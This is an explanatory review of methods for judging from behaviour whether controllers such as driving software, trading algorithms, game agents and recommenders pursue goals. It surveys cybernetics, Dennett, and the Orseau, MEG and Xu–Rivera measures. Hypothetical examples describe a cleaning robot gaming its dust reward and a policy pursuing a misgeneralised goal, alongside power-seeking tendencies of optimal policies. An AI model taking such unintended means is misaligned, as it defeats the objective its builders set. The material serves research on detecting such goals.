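# Testing driving systems, trading algorithms, game agents and recommenders for goal-directed behaviour

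## Narrow controllers and the question of whether they have goals

A narrow controller is a system built for one kind of task that repeatedly chooses actions in response to what it senses, without a human command for each action. The household thermostat is the simplest familiar example, and far more capable ones include driving software, pricing and trading algorithms, game-playing programs and the recommender systems behind video and shopping sites. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to judge from behaviour alone how goal-directed a system is, meaning how far it acts as if it pursued a goal. Two open questions are whether anyone can apply those measures to the controllers already in use, and whether any of these controllers takes steps beyond the objective its builders had in mind.

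People say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, that a chess program wants the opponent's queen, and that a self-driving car wants to get into the left lane. The thermostat only closes a switch when a reading falls below a setting. The chess program compares positions some moves ahead. The driving software passes camera images through a network with a vast number of learned settings, which together produce a rule that nobody wrote down. Talk of wanting is easy to follow in all three cases, but it could be just a manner of speaking. It becomes more than that if it adds something to a plain description of the mechanism, for instance by letting us make correct predictions that we couldn't make from that description, or could make only with far more effort.

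### How the systems choose what to do

A system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. An engineer can write the policy by hand, as with the thermostat, or a program can learn it from data. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define a policy more generally as a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given everything the system has observed and done so far.

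Reinforcement learning is one way to learn a policy. The software tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Usually the running total matters more than the next number, with a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) shrinking the later rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps ahead counts for about 5.9 now. Training therefore favours passing up an immediate reward of 1 if taking it would forfeit the 10.

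A training loop consists of a policy and the process that keeps adjusting it in light of results. Once the adjusting stops and the policy goes into use unchanged, it is a frozen policy. This difference matters when discussing goals because a frozen policy typically receives no reward, though reward shaped it during training. Experiments are needed to determine whether it now behaves as if it were pursuing the reward or something that merely accompanied the reward during training. The reward is itself only a proxy for the designed objective, which is what the builders intended the system to achieve.

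Driving software turns sensor readings into steering and speed in real time. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) describes a model at Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis. The model takes in camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) data and outputs driving actions and predictions of what others on the road will do. Waymo (2026) also describes a separate AI-based safety system on board that monitors every trajectory the driving software proposes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a training loop, with a simulator that trains and tests the driver and a critic that evaluates its performance and looks for weak spots. Anyone testing "the car" for goals has to choose whether to test the learned model, the model plus its safety system, or the whole loop, and the answers could differ.

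A pricing algorithm sets its next price based on its own and its rivals' recent prices. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one per cent. A learning version estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and revises the estimates as sales come in. Trading algorithms work the same way, with buying, selling and waiting as the actions and the gain after costs as the reward. If such an algorithm keeps learning in the market, the deployed system is a training loop rather than a frozen policy.

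A game agent can search, trying out sequences of moves and countermoves before choosing a move, or it can choose a move directly from the board position. AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2016, did both. Orseau and colleagues point out that its policy network, which proposes moves directly, plays at a high level even without search.

A recommender system typically narrows a catalogue to a shortlist, predicts how the user would respond to each item (such as by clicking or watching for some number of minutes) and shows the highest-scoring ones. The user's response then becomes training data. A system that optimises only the next click doesn't account for what the user does next month. If reinforcement learning is used to maximise the total reward over a long series of visits, the user's later behaviour counts towards that total, including any changes the system can cause in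 it.

Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency broadly, as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. All four kinds of system have that capacity, and so does a thermostat. It is harder to determine whether their actions have an aim.

### Feedback, persistence and plasticity

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made an early attempt to define machine purpose in a way that could be checked. Their essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, grew out of the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Working with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to some final condition. The three admit that this is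 vague and tighten it with negative feedback, in which signals from the goal show how far off the machine is and the machine acts to reduce the error.

By this standard, a clock has no purpose, even though its maker had one, because its movement does not tend toward any final state. A gun has none either, since someone can fire it at random. A thermostat and a torpedo that homes in on its target do have purposes. The distinction between what a machine is for and what its own behaviour aims at therefore dates back to at least 1943.

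Feedback accounts very well for the goal-directedness of a car holding its lane, but poorly for that of a chess program. Checkmate is in the future, so it can't send the program a signal, and in a lost position the program's checkmate will never happen. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace the general objection to the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who noted in 1959 that people can seek the Holy Grail without receiving any signal from it.

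Other writers looked for signs of a goal in the pattern of behaviour, an approach that produced two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path toward the goal after a disturbance. For example, if the noise of a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, it turns back toward the ship when the noise fades. Plasticity is the tendency to find a path to the goal from many starting points.

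Lee and McShea turned both into numbers. Their persistence score is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R the share that would do so by chance. If 80 moves in 100 go the right way and chance would give half, P is 0.6. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a line relating the length of the path to the starting distance, so a system that always heads straight for the goal scores 1. Bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient had persistence of around 0.04 through most of the channel and plasticity of 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the goal line lay. A person feeling with one finger for a heat source under a metal plate showed more persistence (0.08 to 0.47 over most distances) and less plasticity, about 0.18. Lee and McShea do not rank the two species on this, since the set-ups had little in common. They do conclude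 that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components that can vary separately.

To use these measures, the experimenter must already know where the goal is, which is an important limitation when testing machines. The experimenter can know a car's destination, but would not know a hidden or unexpected goal. Lee and McShea also say that the scores do not settle whether a system is goal-directed at all. A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom from any starting point and after any push, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

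### Goals as a means of prediction

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent can try to predict a chess computer's next move. The physical stance works from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The design stance works from the program and assumes that every part works as designed. The intentional stance treats the machine as rational and predicts the best move given its goals and information. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the practical choice.

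Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, considers the objection that the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, applies too easily. Someone could suppose that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone knew this beforehand, so the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. They add a lot with a chess program, where the stance picks out, from many legal moves, the perhaps half a dozen worth considering. The stance is worse at predicting a stock trader's exact orders, though it may still give a confident forecast that the trader will not buy utilities today. In Dennett's view, anyone is free to try the stance on anything, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

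Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, also requires that a goal unify facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli, and no physiological account is likely to show what those episodes share. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a goal has little to unify. Orseau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the lengths of mechanical and goal-based descriptions. The mechanical description is simpler for a falling stone, and the two are about equally simple for a thermostat. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is only a few words long. Orseau and colleagues also give a formal version that turns this comparison into a probability.

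For engineered systems, the main alternative to the intentional stance is the design stance. If a pricing rule always undercuts competitors by one per cent, its design is enough to predict what it does, and attributing a goal to it adds nothing. But the design stance predicts only designed behaviour. If a learned policy reliably does something its builders did not intend, across varied circumstances, and some goal would have predicted that behaviour, then attributing the goal to the policy lets us predict what we could not predict from its design.

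### Whose goals, and how much agency

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* treats predictive success as the lowest grade of goal-directedness, one of its five dimensions of agency. A chess engine reaches this grade, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state it keeps seeking out or maintaining. For the higher grade, a system must internally represent how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and use these representations to calculate what to do. A system under merely habitual control has learned which actions work well in which situations but does not represent outcomes. A network that goes straight from observation to action may well be habitual in this sense, even if its behaviour looks purposeful.

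Dung's other dimensions are autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy means acting without a prompt and, in its stronger form, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy means affecting the world without a human go-between, so a driverless taxi has more of it than a game agent, which acts in a virtual world. Intentionality means acting for reasons. It requires beliefs and probably the ability to reflect on one's reasons, and none of the narrow controllers clearly has it. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which is how useful something is for getting something else later. Dung, following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, holds that reinforcement learning systems already have this sensitivity because they train on cumulative reward. If so, instrumental behaviour, meaning action that a system takes because it helps bring about something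 else, is a normal result of reinforcement learning rather than an unusual sign of danger.

In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes "outcome-directedness", which can be identified from behaviour, from "goal-directedness", which requires real internal representations. Tests that observe only behaviour measure outcome-directedness, whatever they are called. (*Goal-directedness* keeps its behavioural sense here.) His *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* discusses interventions meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one. Shea also argues that agents need coherence, a stable way of trading off their aims so that they do not undo their own work. Training on a single reward gives a policy much of this coherence, but a car whose planner and safety checker favour conflicting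 actions might lack it.

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, grants that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that people have imposed those purposes from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. This difference does not depend on being made of organic matter, so AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and Shea sees "tiny hints" of this. On this view, the contrast holds even when a system pursues a goal its makers never wanted, so a trading algorithm pursuing the wrong target would not be a counterexample. The algorithm would also be no safer if Shea were right. The behavioural tests examine what a system's actions tend toward, which can be determined regardless of who supplied the purpose.

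### Steps beyond the designed objective

Reinforcement learning routinely produces instrumental behaviour, so finding some in a narrow controller proves little about whether it has goals. Whom or what the behaviour serves matters more, and a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate the four cases that need to be distinguished.

A cleaning robot stops halfway across the living room, drives to its dock, recharges and comes back. Recharging is an intended means because, although it doesn't clean anything, it lets the robot finish the floor, and the makers wanted the robot to do it.

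Suppose instead that the makers rewarded the robot in training for the amount of dust it picked up, and it learned to tip out its bin and vacuum up the same dust again. Tipping out the bin is an unintended way to get the trained reward. The designed objective was a clean floor, which the reward did not measure.

Suppose the dirt was under the table in every training room. In a new home, the robot steers neatly around the chairs, cleans the spotless floor under the table, and leaves the crumbs by the door. The reward was correct, but the robot is competently pursuing a different goal.

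Finally, suppose the robot knocks over a vase on its way across the room. This is an accident or side effect, whatever the vase was worth, because breaking it gains the robot nothing and the robot would have taken the same path if the vase had not been there.

Only the unintended means and the different goal go beyond the designed objective in the relevant sense, because in both cases the behaviour serves an end that the builders did not choose. If the system has a different goal, it may or may not also take instrumental steps toward it, such as moving a chair to get under the table. A recording is not enough to tell the cases apart. Dust could spill from the bin because of a loose lid, so an observer also needs to know what the makers rewarded and whether the robot would still tip out the bin if doing so earned it nothing.

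## Scoring goal-directedness from recorded behaviour

Three research groups have turned Dennett's test of predictive success into a calculation. Each measure compares how well a goal predicts the system's choices with how well an alternative without goals predicts them. The alternative is a set of simple reflexes in the earliest measure and random behaviour in the other two.

### Device or agent

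Orseau and colleagues call a mechanical description of a system a "device description" and a goal-based one an "agent description". To predict behaviour from an agent description, the observer has to work out which actions would serve the goal.

The observer doesn't know beforehand which device or which agent the system might be, so the method averages over many of each. The observer lists candidate device descriptions, weights each by its prior plausibility, and calculates the probability that each one gives to the actions the system took. The weighted average is M_d. The same calculation over a list of candidate goals gives M_g. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence) gives

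P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

If Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents never make mistakes, a single wrong move would reduce this probability to zero. They instead assume that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over the possible values of ε. A system that often makes mistakes can therefore still qualify as an agent.

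The experimenters tested the method in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares, where a triangle moves in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's input was the kind of square ahead (six kinds) and its own last move (four kinds), which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, possible reflex rules. Agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters steered the triangle themselves, so the results describe only its path, not anything inside it. For each path they calculated the negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a description assigned to the moves. A lower number means a better prediction.

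| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Raising e to the difference between two such numbers gives the odds. For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the odds are about 940 to 1 in favour of the triangle being an agent. For circling, the odds are hundreds of millions to one in favour of it being a device.

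The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives odds of about 98,000 to 1 in favour of the agent description, much higher than the odds from the perfect route to the magenta balloon. The clumsy route provided more evidence because it was longer and its balloon was harder to reach. The odds therefore measure how sure we should be that the agent description is the better of the two, not how single-mindedly the system pursues its goal.

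The formula can also give a high probability to a description that predicts worse than chance. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. But guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would give a negative log likelihood of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than the result for either description. This can happen because the formula divides all the probability between devices and agents, so it helps to check the likelihoods as well as the final probability.

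The answer also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned towards another before arriving. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored 92.14 against 64.49 for the device description, so the triangle looked like a device. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t. The agent description's score fell to 30.30, and the same path now looked overwhelmingly like an agent's.

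A goal missing from the list causes a similar problem. Someone might say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but the agent description could not use that goal because it was not one of the four. For the same reason, a driving policy could look like a set of reflexes if it had a goal that nobody had thought of.

In theory, the observer could list every computable device and every computable goal, giving shorter descriptions more weight. Orseau and colleagues point out that any agent can then pass as a device, because a program that works out the best actions for a goal is itself a device description. The extra length of that program is fixed, which limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour an agent. They suggest also penalising descriptions that take long to compute, which weakens this effect.

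### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random. The goal is expressed as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it would be for a system pursuing that goal.

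A utility function alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system could pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. This is the maximum entropy policy for that level, entropy being a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. It builds in no assumption about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, it has the form

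probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the better actions become more likely, until at infinity the policy always takes the best one. Negative values favour the worse actions.

The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(choice | observation) − log(1/n) ) ]

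Here π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, the sum is over the system's decisions, and n is the number of options at each decision. E_π is the average over the situations the tested policy leads to.

In the simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares and can tell which one holds cheese. It goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

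1. The maximum entropy policy that best predicts this mouse also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69.
2. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The difference is 0.19 nats, the nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, while one that goes there four times in five gets little more than a quarter of that.

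MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding 5 to every utility doesn't change the score, and neither does doubling every utility, because β adjusts to compensate. This matters because utilities have no natural unit. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would improve the average log prediction for a mouse that always finds the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour hadn't changed. Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change the score either, so a mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, the same as one that finds it four times in five. They suggest that anyone who wants to distinguish these cases could put a minus sign before the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

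The score also ranges from zero, for a policy that chooses at random, to the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 138.6 for a hundred choices among four. Longer tasks can provide more evidence, so a raw score from a long drive can't sensibly be compared with one from a single price change.

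Finally, the score is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes the weather, every policy achieves the same "weather utility". The most random policy that achieves it chooses actions entirely at random, so assuming the mouse has a weather goal predicts its actions no better than chance.

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP), which models a task as states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state. Their algorithm starts with a guess for β and works back from the last step to find the maximum entropy policy for that β. It raises β if the tested policy earns more utility than this one and lowers β if the tested policy earns less, repeating until the two policies earn the same utility.

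Sometimes nobody knows which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender suspected of influencing its users' preferences in an unknown direction. In that case the algorithm also searches over utility functions, using a neural network that assigns a utility to each state. The search can miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound on the goal-directedness score. The same paper has a theorem on when something that is only a means to a goal will look like a goal itself.

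### Two experiments beside a cliff

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 on the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

The first experiment tested policies that took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. As expected, the score for the true reward fell as ε rose, from 2.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.003 at 0.7. When the algorithm searched for a utility function itself, the scores at the same values of ε were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

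The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that acts at random only a tenth of the time, given that fully optimal policies scored between 16.8 and 37.8 in the second experiment. This is probably because a maximum entropy policy rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while these policies were as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. The true reward predicts such behaviour badly, and the search found other utility functions that predicted it much better. A machine that pursues the right goal but errs in an unexpected way could get a misleadingly low score for the same reason.

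The second experiment used only optimal policies and widened the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Score with a search for the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall in the first column of scores to the task getting easier. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this pattern. The searched scores stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that values only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does. With a one-square goal, the search scored below the known reward, which can happen because the search yields only a lower bound.

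The four-square result is a reason for caution when looking for unintended goals. The policy was optimal for the wide goal, yet a narrower goal predicted its behaviour almost twice as well. An investigator who found the same pattern in a driving system would be mistaken to conclude that training had instilled the wrong goal, because the car might prefer the nearest of several equally good parking spaces.

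### Policies that are optimal for something

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would be easier to compute for realistic systems. They start from the policy and ask how likely one would be to arrive at it by optimising some reward, compared with picking a policy blindly. They draw policies in three ways:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for every state.
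- Uniform reward sampling gives every state or transition (a step from one state to another) a random reward, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but leaves many of the rewards at or near zero. To do well, a policy has to look further ahead.

The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is then a likelihood ratio, for instance

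G(π₀) = P(π₀ | random rewards) / P(π₀ | random policy)

with sparse rewards as an alternative on top. The bottom of the fraction is easy to calculate. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, so each has a chance of about one in a million. The top is very hard, because infinitely many reward functions could lead to the same policy. Xu and Rivera avoid the calculation by training a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If it gives a probability p that a policy came from reward sampling, Bayes' rule makes G equal to p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.9 means that G is 9.

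The first test used 10,000 randomly generated deterministic MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay put. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy stayed put, followed by how many other states lay within one step of the states it visited. Policies that were optimal for some reward tended to keep moving and to visit states from which many others could be reached. This agrees with earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies often seek power, meaning access to many possible outcomes.

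The classifier did worse at telling sparse rewards from ordinary random ones. It also did poorly when actions had random outcomes, because the optimal policies were then spread so evenly that the most common one turned up only one to three times in 10,000 draws. The clues are also specific to the setting. For example, a taxi that has reached its destination should stay put, so its staying there doesn't suggest that it lacks a goal.

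A larger trial used Taxi, a simple simulated game with 500 states. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers were less reliable on unfamiliar policies. In one test, the researchers altered 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The goal-directedness ratings should have dropped, but they hardly changed. Xu and Rivera count this test as a failure and call the Taxi results as a whole inconclusive.

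They also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, taking the training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word) or from only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations then correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems, from the sparsest training signal to the densest. This is the largest system that any of the three groups tested, but the classifier did not use the models' behaviour. It detected how sparse the training signal had been, and the experiment does not show whether a sparse signal makes a language model more goal-directed.

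### Choosing what to measure, and getting hold of it

Every measure of this kind has to avoid a trivial answer. If a utility function gives a system one point whenever it does what it would do anyway, then any deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation, is uniquely optimal and gets the maximum MEG score. A thermostat would score as high as a chess program. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting the investigator define utility over variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as the states of the environment. They note that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore tell us little.

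The choice of variables matters in less extreme cases too. Suppose a robotaxi's policy steers to minimise its time near cyclists, but an investigator records only whether the car reached its destination. The record has no variable for cyclists, so it cannot reveal this goal. Recording the same quantity more coarsely or finely can also change the score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a low score may only mean that the evidence is missing.

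Recordings alone are also not enough. Recorded runs can stand in for the tested policy, because averaging over them gives an unbiased estimate of the score. But the investigator must compare that policy with the maximum entropy policies, which requires running other policies in the environment or a good simulator to learn what would have happened if the system had chosen differently. An outsider with a year of a driving company's trip logs would still lack the simulator that the company has for its own cars. A simulator for a pricing algorithm would have to include rivals and customers, and one for a recommender would have to include users.

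Large environments are a further obstacle. The algorithm can work through all 40 squares of CliffWorld, but not every position in Go or every possible camera image. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the quantities by sampling, which would make the result an approximate lower bound, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable in large settings.

Scores can also be sensitive to small differences between policies. Two policies that agree almost everywhere but differ in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and so get completely different scores. MacDermott and colleagues think testing a system while deliberately changing its environment might distinguish real goals from accidental ones.

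### Can the score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They first consider a version of the mouse example with no cheese. A mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about would then do equally well, so they say the definition makes every system goal-directed towards everything it cannot influence.

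MEG gives the opposite result, since it scores zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but respond that zero is also the highest score available in that case. All behaviours tie, so the zero does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but this is only a limited problem for MEG if the score is read as evidence. A grid without cheese offers no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so zero is a reasonable score, though it would be wrong to report it as "no goal".

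In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so the mouse's choice affects only its path. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the zero-influence result applies depends on how one formalises the case. If utility depends only on the final outcome, every policy earns the same, so the only maximum entropy policy is the random one and the score is zero. If the modeller also counts how soon the mouse falls in or from which side, the score can be above zero.

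Their objection about the grain of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Behaviour in one setting often fits all of these. The four-square goal in CliffWorld is a numerical example, because the narrower goal predicted the policy better than the goal the policy was optimal for. More varied tests can rule out some candidates, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

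Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse that competes for the cheese, so the best move for each mouse depends on what the other will do. MEG's causal models describe a single decision-maker, and the game-theoretic models that handle several become exponentially harder to solve as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a practical problem for cars in traffic and for pricing algorithms, whose environment consists largely of other pricing algorithms. An investigator could make the score computable again by holding the rivals' policies fixed and treating them as part of the environment, but the score would then hold only for those rivals.

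Looking inside a system may not show whether it is goal-directed either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in many different ways. The experiment is weak evidence against internal tests in general, because it used raw weights from very simple networks, whereas Xu and Rivera used a model's activations while it was running.

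Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion from within reinforcement learning. They argue that nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without first settling where the system ends, which variables count as causes, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their example is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Someone could say that this is its goal, and ruling that out requires some further principle. The results could also depend on where investigators draw the system's boundary, since one might treat a whole neural network as the agent and another only its last few layers.

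*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a fact about the observer's perspective. It proposes instead to sort systems into three classes by how they process information, with agency possible only in the highest class.

A score on any of the three measures depends on the chosen model, but it isn't arbitrary once the model is fixed. Two investigators who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the environment will get the same MEG score for the same policy, apart from errors in the search. Dennett likewise distinguished choosing the intentional stance from succeeding with it. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if the people using them state their assumptions.

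### Bad planning or strange goals

A trading algorithm that loses money every day may be trying to make a profit and planning badly, or trying to lose money and planning perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish between such explanations.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits a policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any errors and biases. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy, any reward function can be part of such a pair, because one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour. More recordings don't help, since the proof already assumes that the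 observer knows the whole policy.

One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For the trading algorithm, these would be:

- It has no preferences, and its planner produces these trades regardless.
- It wants to make exactly the trades it makes, and does so perfectly.
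- It wants to avoid exactly those trades, and fails every time.

This is because any explanation of the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, and each of these adds very little to that. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little, because a short program can turn "wants profit and plans fairly well" into "wants losses and plans badly to the same degree". Both explanations produce the same behaviour. MEG has the same limitation, since it gives equal scores for seeking the cheese and for avoiding it.

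Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add assumptions that cannot be inferred from the behaviour itself. All three measures rely on such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes a best action and otherwise errs at random. MEG is based on the assumption that serious errors are rarer than minor ones, and Xu and Rivera assume policies that are optimal or nearly so. A system whose errors follow another pattern could get a low score, or a high score for the wrong goal.

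Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about inferring human preferences, and the problem is less severe for engineered systems. The builders of a trading algorithm know what reward they trained it on and that training increased this reward. This makes it a poor explanation that the algorithm aims to lose money and plans very badly, even though that would fit its trades. An outside observer who sees only the trades doesn't have this information.

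### Attempts with larger systems

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that all three measures confuse wanting a result with being able to get it. The mouse that finds the cheese four times in five might have a poor sense of smell and be trying as hard as it can. They therefore compare a system's performance R with the performance R_c that it could achieve by making full use of its abilities, and with the performance R₀ of random choice:

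GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

A system that builds a tower 17 cm high scores 0.75 if random choice would build one of 14 cm and full use of the system's abilities would build one of 18 cm. To find R_c, the result of full use of a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested language models on each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. Models often took fewer measurements when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most did not make full use of their abilities.

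This approach works on large models but would be hard to apply to narrow controllers. An experimenter can ask a language model to measure a block and do nothing else. A Go network or a pricing algorithm doesn't take such requests, so the experimenter would have to find another way to test what it can do.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, on navigating grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, and compared its moves with those of an optimal policy. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. In grids with no door, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It's hard to tell from the moves alone whether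 the model had a small extra goal or mistakenly believed it needed the key. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid and some planned moves from the model's activations, and they argue that studies of goals need this kind of internal evidence as well as behaviour.

All these measures require someone to have already picked out the system to be tested. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tried to do without that step. They took a network trained to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid and used it as a starting model of what an agent is like. A new system began from that model and watched a different agent head for a corner while a decoy moved at random. After 35 rounds it could imitate the real agent almost as well as the original performed, so in effect it had learned to ignore the decoy. Kuhn and colleagues chose a starting network similar in structure to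 the one it had to recognise, and they haven't yet tested the method with several real agents or with parts of the grid hidden.

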